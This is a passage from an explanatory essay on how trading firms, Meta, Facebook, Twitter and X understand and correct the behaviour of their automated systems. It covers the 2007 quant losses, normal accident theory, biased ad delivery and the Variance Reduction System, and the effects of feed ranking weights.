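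The funds would not discuss their losses publicly, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, ran a simple strategy of the same type on historical prices to see when it would have lost money. They hypothesize that at least one large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Many other funds had independently arrived at similar portfolios, so the sale moved prices against them. Their losses made some of them sell too, which moved prices further.

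Borrowing makes such a loop stronger. Suppose a fund with $10 million of its own money holds positions worth $80 million, and its rules cap positions at eight times its own money. A 2% loss costs it $1.6 million, which leaves $8.4 million of its own money and $78.4 million of positions. The cap is now $67.2 million, so the fund must sell $11.2 million, or 14% of what it holds. The rule protects the fund's lenders and investors, but if other funds hold the same shares and follow the same rule, each fund's sales lower the share price and cause losses for the others.

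Khandani and Lo (2011) followed up with transaction data in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* and traced the main sale to 6 August, between the opening of the market and 1 p.m. They also found signs that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing money from the market on 8 August. Prices rebounded sharply on 10 August, which suggests that forced selling had moved them, rather than bad news about the companies. The evidence is indirect and does not identify the fund that sold first.

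Managers in 2007 had days to react, compared with minutes for traders in 2010, but the extra time did not help much because a manager could not see competitors' portfolios. Even someone who understood a fund's model perfectly would not have known how many other funds held the same shares, or how soon those funds would have to sell.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one part's failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another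 part that can interact with the rest, and it can make people overconfident. Managers accepted the space shuttle Challenger's cold-weather launch in 1986 partly because a second rubber seal backed up the first, but both seals failed.

A group of researchers replied that some organizations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and called these high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described them by five traits:

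- **Preoccupation with failure:** staff look for small faults and report them.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they do not settle for the first easy explanation of an incident.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they keep close track of what is happening day to day.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they prepare to contain and recover from surprises.
- **Deference to expertise:** in an emergency the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

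Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow's theory implies high accident rates for aircraft and nuclear weapons, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Perrow conceded that he may have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. The reliability researchers credited organizational culture with safety that engineers had built in. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake.

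On this view, coupling is a design choice, and loosening it usually sacrifices some efficiency for safety. A trading firm can make that choice for its own systems, but no single firm designs the market. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, argue that automated markets have both of Perrow's properties. Thousands of participants with different strategies trade on dozens of US venues, and the fastest algorithms respond to each other's orders within millionths of a second. Min and Borch cite estimates that about fourteen small flash crashes occur on an average trading day. Most go largely unnoticed, which suggests that accidents can be frequent without often being disastrous.

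### How careful firms can make a market less stable

Min and Borch studied whether high-reliability practices could work in such a market. With colleagues, they conducted 189 interviews with market participants at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also visited Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies, and read the firm's internal incident reports.

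One report describes how Tyler Capital shut down its trading system because staff could not monitor it well enough. The system ran on a server beside the CME's computers near Chicago, and staff in London monitored it through a network with two transatlantic cables. The network's operator had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both, but one morning in February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor did. Staff could no longer monitor the system at full speed. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool from the CME, judged it inadequate and used the kill switch. Trading firms routinely do this when they are losing money, but Tyler Capital's system was still trading normally. Staff later reviewed both the outage and their response to it.

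In terms of the five tests, the firm treated a failure of detection as sufficient reason to intervene, and someone had the authority to decide. Knight had no rule for either. Even so, the whole process took almost 30 minutes, and Knight's losses built up in only 45. Min and Borch conclude that firms also need automatic safeguards that act at the speed of the trading. Tyler Capital is also not a typical firm. It agreed to be named, probably in part because it hoped to set an example, and Min and Borch think it has gone further than most of its competitors.

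The most important finding is that a firm's precautions can make the market as a whole less stable. Trading firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange and check it against a slower public feed. On the day of the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds ran about 0.008 seconds late on average, but for several stocks its data reached the public feed more than 20 seconds late. Many firms' programs detected the mismatch and stopped trading, as their designers intended. A firm that cannot trust its data is right to stop trading, but each firm that stopped left fewer buyers in the market.

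Suppose ten firms are each ready to buy 500 contracts. If one stops because of a fault in its own system, the other nine will still buy 4,500. If all ten compare the same two feeds, one delay can remove demand for all 5,000 at once, even though each program would work when tested separately. CFTC and SEC staff wrote, in a passage reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), that one participant's withdrawal may matter little, but that a liquidity crisis can develop if many withdraw together.

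Stop-loss orders, which sell a holding automatically once its price falls to a set level, can interact in a similar way. One firm's sale can lower the price enough to trigger another's. The orders stay hidden until they are triggered, so nobody can see how many are waiting.

How much the data delays contributed to the 2010 crash is uncertain. The official report concluded that the pauses they caused did not play a dominant role. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades began arriving late at about the time the crash began, and that prices recovered just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started labelling the reports as late. The labels, rather than the CME's five-second pause, may therefore have brought buyers back, though Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary. There is less doubt that falling prices triggered firms' internal risk limits, since the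 official report describes firms reducing or halting their trading for that reason.

Tyler Capital's kill switch protected the firm itself, but even a better one would not have kept other firms in the market. Min and Borch therefore propose market-wide measures alongside careful practice in each firm. One such measure is stricter duties for market makers, the firms that receive benefits from an exchange in return for continually offering to buy and sell. These duties would still have to let a firm stop trading if its own system failed. The existing duties are light. When Min and Borch checked in 2021, the London Stock Exchange required its derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam had the same requirement but waived it in periods of extreme volatility.

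## Do advertising platforms know who their ads reach, and why?

An advertising platform should be much better placed than a trading firm to know what its optimizer is doing, because it runs the market in which its advertisers compete. It holds every bid, makes every prediction and records every ad it shows, while a trading firm cannot see its competitors' code or portfolios. Outside researchers have still found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows ads to audiences the advertisers never asked for.

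### How an auction picks an audience

An advertiser gives Meta an ad, a description of the people who may see it and a goal such as clicks. Advertisers generally also set a budget and let Meta bid on their behalf. Whenever a user reaches a spot where an ad could appear, Meta gathers the ads aimed at that user and shows the one with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

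Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score estimates how good the ad's images and text are. Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers, and the advertiser sees none of them.

Suppose a forestry company advertises jobs to equal numbers of men and women, and the bid is $2 per click. Meta predicts that 1.5% of the men and 1% of the women will click, and the quality score adds half a cent. The ad is then worth 3.5 cents when the user is a man and 2.5 cents when the user is a woman. It faces the same competition for both groups:

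| Value of the best rival ad | Slots in each group | Job ad shown to men | Job ad shown to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 cents | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 4 cents | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

The audience was 80% male, although the targeting was equal and the predictions differed by only half a percentage point. Each auction has a single winner, so an ad with a small disadvantage can lose most of them.

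Competition from other advertisers can produce the same audience. Suppose Meta predicts a 1.5% click rate for everyone, but other advertisers pay more to reach women, so every rival ad is worth one cent more in the women's slots. The job ad now wins only 200 of those slots, and its audience is again 80% male. Counting who saw the ad would not show which explanation was right.

Neither version involves a malfunction like Knight's. If women are less likely to click on forestry jobs, the first prediction is accurate and the auction is raising its objective as designed. That objective does not include giving men and women an equal chance to see a job.

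### Ads with identical targeting and different audiences

Before 2019, researchers suspected that delivery could skew an audience in these ways, but they had not separated the platform's effect from the advertiser's. Facebook responded to a housing discrimination lawsuit by saying that the US government had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a role. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the platform's role in *Discrimination through optimization* by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of their own ads and changing one feature at a time.

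They first varied the daily budget. The same ad, aimed at the same people, reached an audience that was over 55% male on the smallest budgets and under 45% male on the largest. This fits the second version of the forestry example, in which a low bidder loses the auctions to reach women, which are more expensive.

The content of the ad had a larger effect. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female, although both had the same targeting and budget. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the two audiences almost completely switched within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

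To find out whether software was classifying the pictures, the researchers made some of them 98% transparent. Users saw a blank white square, but the image file still held the original data. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects and about 45% men for those of stereotypically female subjects, much like the visible versions. Users could not have been responding to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's automated predictions must have caused the difference.

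The job ads covered eleven occupations, each with five different images, and all ran during the same 24 hours with the same target audience. Competition from other advertisers was therefore the same for every occupation. The audience for lumber job ads was more than 90% male and more than 70% white. The audience for janitor job ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black, and the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female. Among housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to more than 72%, depending on the property.

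Facebook did not report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of white voters in some media markets and Black voters in others, then used Facebook's location figures to infer which group had seen an ad. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen areas, a share that stayed fairly constant from ad to ad. They caution that their results describe only the ads they ran and cannot show how skewed job and housing ads are in general.

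Facebook could have detected the skew by sex itself, because it already gave advertisers figures on the sex of the people they reached. But it had no direct measure of racial skew unless it chose to build one, because Meta's user database holds neither stated nor inferred race, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a review that the later settlement required.

Facebook's first remedy, adopted in 2019 to settle several lawsuits, was to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, sex or postal code. It also offered them Special Ad Audiences, a tool that found users similar to those on an advertiser's list. According to Imana and colleagues, an audit by Piotr Sapiezynski and others found that the tool's audiences were still demographically biased. The rest of the data still contained patterns associated with the removed categories.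 *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), a later audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, found evidence of racial skew in education ads as well.

### A second optimizer to correct the first

The US government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act, and the two sides settled within days. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in ad delivery. In January 2023 the department announced that the two sides had agreed on targets for this Variance Reduction System (VRS). A court would oversee the system until 27 June 2026, the first court oversight of Meta's ad delivery.

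The VRS compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. For each group it calculates an eligible ratio, the group's share of all the ads that the target audience saw in the previous 30 days. It also calculates a delivery ratio, the group's share of the impressions for this particular ad, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one user. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

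Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but 80% of the ad's impressions go to men, the variance is ½ × (30% + 30%) = 30%. This means 30% of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers built the correction. Users report their own sex. For race, Meta estimates probabilities from surname and postal code, uses only totals for groups of users, and adds random noise to protect privacy. The measurements are therefore late and imprecise. The engineers chose reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn rewards, partly because it can learn from such feedback.

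When a housing ad enters an auction, the controller receives a numerical summary of the user and information about which groups the ad has under-served so far. It then either multiplies the advertiser's bid or leaves it unchanged. In training, it was rewarded for extra impressions in under-served groups and penalized for extra impressions in over-served ones. The controller doesn't receive the user's race or sex, so it can succeed only if the summary contains patterns that correlate with them, and the same kind of correlation can produce the skew it is meant to correct.

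In the forestry example, raising the bid for women by half makes the ad worth 3.5 cents for both groups and evens out the audience. In the version where rivals pay more for women, raising it by a third also evens out the audience. The controller works under either explanation because it responds to the measured difference and keeps adjusting, so a company can correct who its ads reach without being able to explain why they reached the wrong people. Knight's order router lacked this kind of check, which compares what went in with what came out.

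Someone must still decide what the right audience is. Timmaraju and colleagues write that even experts have struggled to say what fairness should mean in advertising. The settlement uses the eligible audience as the standard for housing ads, so it does not correct any imbalance in the advertiser's own targeting.

### What the compliance reports measured

The settlement did not require every ad to meet the standard. It set a minimum share of housing ads whose variance had to stay within 10%, and another for 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. For May to August 2024, the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions were:

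| Measure | Required share of ads | Share Meta achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated each figure and found no difference from Meta's. Both calculations started from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match does not confirm the totals themselves. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the confidence level required to assign a user to a racial group. It judged Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. But it had no access to the individual records behind the totals, and it ran no ads of its own.

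Imana and colleagues ran that missing test with 36 pairs of ads for hair products, golf, education, insurance and finance. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, because Meta applies the VRS to any ad that its advertiser labels that way. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The effect on variance by sex was harder to see because 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads in the other pairs were already below 5%.

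The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging across the ads that the VRS had corrected. This method assumes that the VRS was adjusting ads towards the right ratios, which favours the conclusion that it worked. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the VRS pulls different ads towards a similar audience than that this audience is the correct one.

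### What the system leaves uncorrected

The official metric counts impressions as a proxy for opportunity. Imana and colleagues point out that if the eligible audience were half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance by sex. They do not claim that Meta does this, but it would not show up in the compliance figures.

The figures also give small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing ads have a similar distribution, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. This is a gap in the rules, and nobody has shown that Meta exploits it.

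The researchers found that ads under the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and that the price of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, the disparity between demographic groups shrank, but both groups saw the ad less often, including the one that had been underserved.

This loss was avoidable in their tests. The researchers ran four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and split a $20 budget equally among them. These campaigns generally reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at lower cost. Most advertisers could not do this because they do not know their audience's demographics, but Meta could do it using the estimates it already makes. The method would require sorting individual users by estimated race, which Meta designed the VRS to avoid.

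Job ads provide the clearest evidence on whether Meta can't remove the remaining skew or chooses not to. The settlement covers only housing, but in October 2023 Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* announced that the company had extended the VRS to US job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Its audience was 60–65% Black without the VRS, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit label. The job and credit results put the variance above the 10% limit that applies to housing.

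They conclude that Meta applies a looser standard where the law does not bind it. That is plausible, since Meta corrected the same ad more strongly under a different label. But the evidence covers only one ad and three audiences, and outsiders cannot see whether Meta chose weaker settings or the controller performed worse in those categories. If Meta chose weaker settings, it could reduce the skew in job ads but has decided to tolerate it.

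On 10 October 2025 France's Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, found that Facebook's system for showing job ads treated users differently by sex and that this was indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, so the finding does not require that Meta intended the result. Meta rejected the decision. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that the campaign group Global Witness had brought the case with two French women's organizations.

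The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also found sex discrimination in how Meta shows job ads. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the case in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* in October 2026. Global Witness had paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures, and found that the audiences still differed by sex. Ali and colleagues used the same basic method.

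### The 2021 memo on data

The VRS works on the output of the ad system. In a 2021 memo, which the technology site Motherboard later obtained, privacy engineers who worked on Facebook's advertising products described a problem with the system's inputs. The Washington Examiner's *Leaked memo* quotes them as writing that the company did not have "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. They wrote that they could not confidently promise regulators that "we will not use X data for Y purpose". TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests* quotes their explanation that the company had built systems "with open borders".

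According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Facebook spokesperson replied that "it's simply inaccurate to conclude" from the document that the company could not comply with privacy regulations. This reply concerns legal compliance and does not contradict the engineers' description of their systems. A company might comply with a rule without being able to prove it. The engineers also worried about proof, because without it they saw a greater risk of "mistakes and misrepresentation" in what the company told regulators.

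The memo is strong evidence about data because people who worked on the problem wrote it for their colleagues. If they were right, Facebook could not reliably keep a given piece of information out of a given use, so it could not reliably keep a promise not to use information about users' sex when choosing who sees a housing ad. That would be a failure to specify and to detect, even if nobody misused any data.

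The memo is much weaker evidence about ranking. Engineers who cannot trace where a user's postal code has been used may still be able to count who saw an ad, change a bid or switch a model off. Less than two years after the memo, Meta began correcting housing ads by measuring their audiences, without first having to trace every piece of data that had shaped them. Perfect records of data use would not have prevented the skew, because a model can reproduce a category that nobody gave it, as with Netflix's thumbnails.

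## Do social media companies know what their feeds reward?

A social media company chooses the formula that ranks posts in its feed, so its engineers can look up how many points a post earns for each user action. It is harder for them to know which posts will earn the most points, or what people will start posting once they notice what the formula rewards. Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is the best-documented case, because the company's researchers studied the results and a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked their findings.

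### How a feed ranks two posts

The score that orders a feed is mainly a weighted sum, as in the earlier example of likes and comments:

Score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts, so a company can check them against what users go on to do. The weights are the company's judgement of how much each action is worth, and click records cannot prove that judgement right.

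Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the points that Facebook used in 2018. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Leaving the multipliers out, two invented posts would score as follows:

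| | A neighbour's holiday photo | An attack on a local politician |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a significant comment | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of a reshare with text | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score if every action counts 1 | 0.215 | 0.10 |
| Score with Facebook's 2018 points | 0.65 | 1.55 |

Switching from equal weights to Facebook's moves the attack ahead of the photo into first place, although the predictions stay the same. A feed can therefore promote quarrels even if its model predicts users' behaviour perfectly.

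### What Facebook wanted from the 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the teams that built its products a new goal. They had been trying to show each user relevant posts, and were now to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research that consuming media passively, especially video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He warned that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would probably fall. The new objective was a score called meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

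Facebook also had another motive, which it publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined".

That worry shaped the weights. A CNN report carried by KVIA describes an internal note on how Facebook set them. The company analysed experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. On that account, a comment earned so many points largely because comments encouraged people to post again. Facebook could measure that effect, but it is a poor test of whether a conversation was meaningful, because an angry reply may prompt someone to post again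 as surely as a kind one.

By Facebook's own measures, the change partly worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in May, according to Gizmodo, an employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" in a presentation. Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

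### What researchers and political parties told Facebook

That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended heavily on Facebook and had just lost 13% of its traffic, so he also had a commercial reason to object.

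Facebook's data scientists concluded that the feed's heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In an April 2019 report, two researchers described what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change to the feed had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

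Similar reports from four countries are somewhat credible, even though a party that posts more attacks has an obvious interest in blaming Facebook, particularly since Facebook's own analysis of reshares suggested the same thing. Outside data are harder to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz cite a finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% over 15 months, but that period began before the feed changed, with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics and the "angry" reaction dominated many news pages. Nieman Lab, which reported the figures, cautioned that the same content might have risen without the algorithm promoting it.

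Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This is true, but the researchers had made a narrower claim, that the change rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were adapting to it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook employed a team to find and reduce such problems.

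### Which corrections Facebook made

The integrity team, which worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed several corrections. In April 2019 one data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The team later concentrated on a part of the score called downstream MSI, which raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests on civic and health information, weakening this part reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

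Anna Stepanov, who led work on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the correction to other subjects. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was therefore judging a correction to MSI by whether it lowered MSI. In August 2021 the company announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

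In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight of comments high. If comments kept their 30 points, the attack in the example would still outscore the photo, 0.98 to 0.51. Narayanan suspects that the cut helped posts designed to provoke comments, which are often divisive, though he says nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents.

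Facebook had failed to predict what its formula would reward. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had become too complex for Facebook to understand how the change might backfire. But surveys showed signs of trouble within months, and by spring 2019 Facebook's researchers had identified reshares as a likely cause.

### A difference Twitter could measure but not explain

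Twitter could study its feed more directly because it kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline when it introduced personalized ranking in 2016. The old timeline showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. The researchers, most of whom worked for Twitter, tracked posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020.

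They defined amplification as the extra reach that a set of posts had on the ranked timeline. At 0%, users in both groups were equally likely to see one of the posts, and at 100%, users with the ranked timeline were twice as likely to see one. In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right had higher amplification than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower amplification than moderate ones, so the results did not support the common belief that ranking favours extremes.

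The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians, whose amplification had no significant link to their party, so a company that checked only individual accounts would have missed it. Overlapping audiences can produce this result. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and every politician reaches 100 people on the old timeline and 200 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. On the old timeline, no two politicians share an audience, so each party reaches 200 people. On the ranked timeline, the first party's politicians still have separate audiences, so the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is also 100%. The second party's politicians now reach many of the same people, so the party reaches only 250 and its amplification is 25%.

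The comparison was imperfect. People in the holdout group saw posts that users with ranked timelines had shared, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the true one. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking being studied kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, but left the cause to further research. Twitter acknowledged in its announcement that explaining the pattern was "a significantly more difficult question" than finding it. The company said amplification would be a problem if it came from how the algorithm was built, as opposed to how people interacted with it. The experiment could not separate these two causes, because a ranking model learns from people's interactions, so Twitter did not learn whether it needed to correct the effect or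 what it would have to change.

### When Facebook and Instagram failed to hold posts back

Facebook lowers the rank of some posts instead of deleting them, including posts from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught spreading false claims. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), citing an internal report, says the software had stopped demoting those accounts' posts and was distributing them, which raised their views by as much as 30%. The software also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

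The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, five months after they first noticed the surge. The fault dated from 2019 but, like Knight's Power Peg code, had no noticeable effect for years.

Meta's engineers wrote in the internal report that the failure had exposed as many as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". But Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, said in The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) that it had affected "only a very small number of views", because the great majority of posts are not eligible for demotion. Both accounts could be right if the failure could have affected half of all views but few of those views involved posts that Facebook meant to demote.

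Osborne also told The Verge that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on Meta's metrics. That is weak reassurance if those metrics mainly track engagement. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. A broken demotion system might therefore leave engagement unchanged or raise it.

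On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world found Reels, the app's feed of short videos, full of beatings and killings. Duffy reports in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* that many of the videos carried Instagram's own "sensitive content" label, so Instagram had recognized at least some of them as violent and recommended them anyway. Meta apologized the next day and said it had fixed an error, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*.

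A later investigation by CBS News quotes Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 pages of violent videos. That day he saw posts from months earlier go viral and gained an estimated 200,000 followers. He believed that Instagram had changed its algorithm and that his videos spread because they held people's attention best. He was guessing, but the same pattern would be expected if a filter had failed and posts were ranked by their engagement score without it.

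The investigation also found violent content spreading when Instagram had not reported a malfunction. Instagram's policy was not to recommend violent content, yet its "suggested for you" feature recommended more than 300 accounts that Instagram had already flagged for sensitive posts. CBS then searched for the same 30 or so terms on Instagram and TikTok. It found 116 violent accounts with 4.4 million followers on Instagram and 40 with 132,000 followers on TikTok. TikTok deletes many videos that Instagram only labels, so the difference may be due more to TikTok's stricter rule about what can stay on the platform than to better ranking.

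### Simple workings, unpredictable effects

Narayanan thinks feeds are simple in design but unpredictable in effect, partly because nobody can predict which posts will spread. He cites a 2016 study in which the best model explained no more than half of the variation in how often people retweeted a post. A model that used only information about the post's author, and none about its content, did almost as well.

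He traces the rest of the difficulty to two habits of thought among Facebook's engineers. They wanted the system to treat all content neutrally unless it broke or nearly broke the rules, and they trusted data over their own judgement of what people should see. They therefore used one formula for jokes, news and health advice, with only a few weights to adjust, which in his view is partly why Facebook had little control. The company's correction in 2020 supports him, since it was able to treat civic and health posts separately once it decided to.

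The demotion bug fits his argument less well. Facebook's engineers didn't need a theory of human behaviour to know what the software should have done, yet they took five months to find out why it wasn't doing it. The software that runs a feed may be hard to understand even when the feed's design is easy to understand.

### X hands ranking to a language-model architecture

X (formerly Twitter) released the code for a new ranking system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The system adapts the architecture of Grok-1, a large language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to predict user actions instead of writing text. According to X (2026), the model estimates how likely each of 15 actions is on each post. Likes and reposts raise the weighted score, while blocking, muting and reporting lower it.

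In August 2026 X released much more, including its weights and filters. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. The 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. Li and Gao note that the August weights cut the reply to 5.

Published weights still do not explain what the model has learned. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) illustrate this in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, which examined an earlier release, from 2025. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025, those multipliers no longer ran, but the ranking model received the author's checkmark as an input. The 2025 code therefore shows that the checkmark may matter, but not how much, or even whether it helps.

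X's own engineers are better placed, because they have the model. They could score pairs of posts that differ only in the checkmark, which is one of the tests Bekavac and Mayer recommend. But a company has to think of a question before it can test a learned system, whereas someone reading written rules might find a problem by accident.

The 2025 code also used Grok to label posts, for example as "spam", "slop" or "low quality", and included filters that could remove some of the labelled posts. The release did not define these terms, because the labelling happens inside the language model. Bekavac and Mayer also found that the code still contained three disused pipelines from 2023, which referred to 36 settings that no longer existed. Unlike Knight's abandoned function, these pipelines had no connection to the live feed, but an auditor who did not check this could easily have mistaken them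 for working parts.

### What does a reply measure?

Li and Gao tested whether better weights would help. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election, and looked at posts that linked to unreliable sources. Changing the weights did little to reduce these posts' exposure relative to posts that linked to reliable sources, and sometimes increased it. They argue that this is because the score is a sum, so enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for unreliable sources and 46.4% for reliable ones. In the simulation, it worked better to reduce a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes, which Li and Gao treat as signs of thought.

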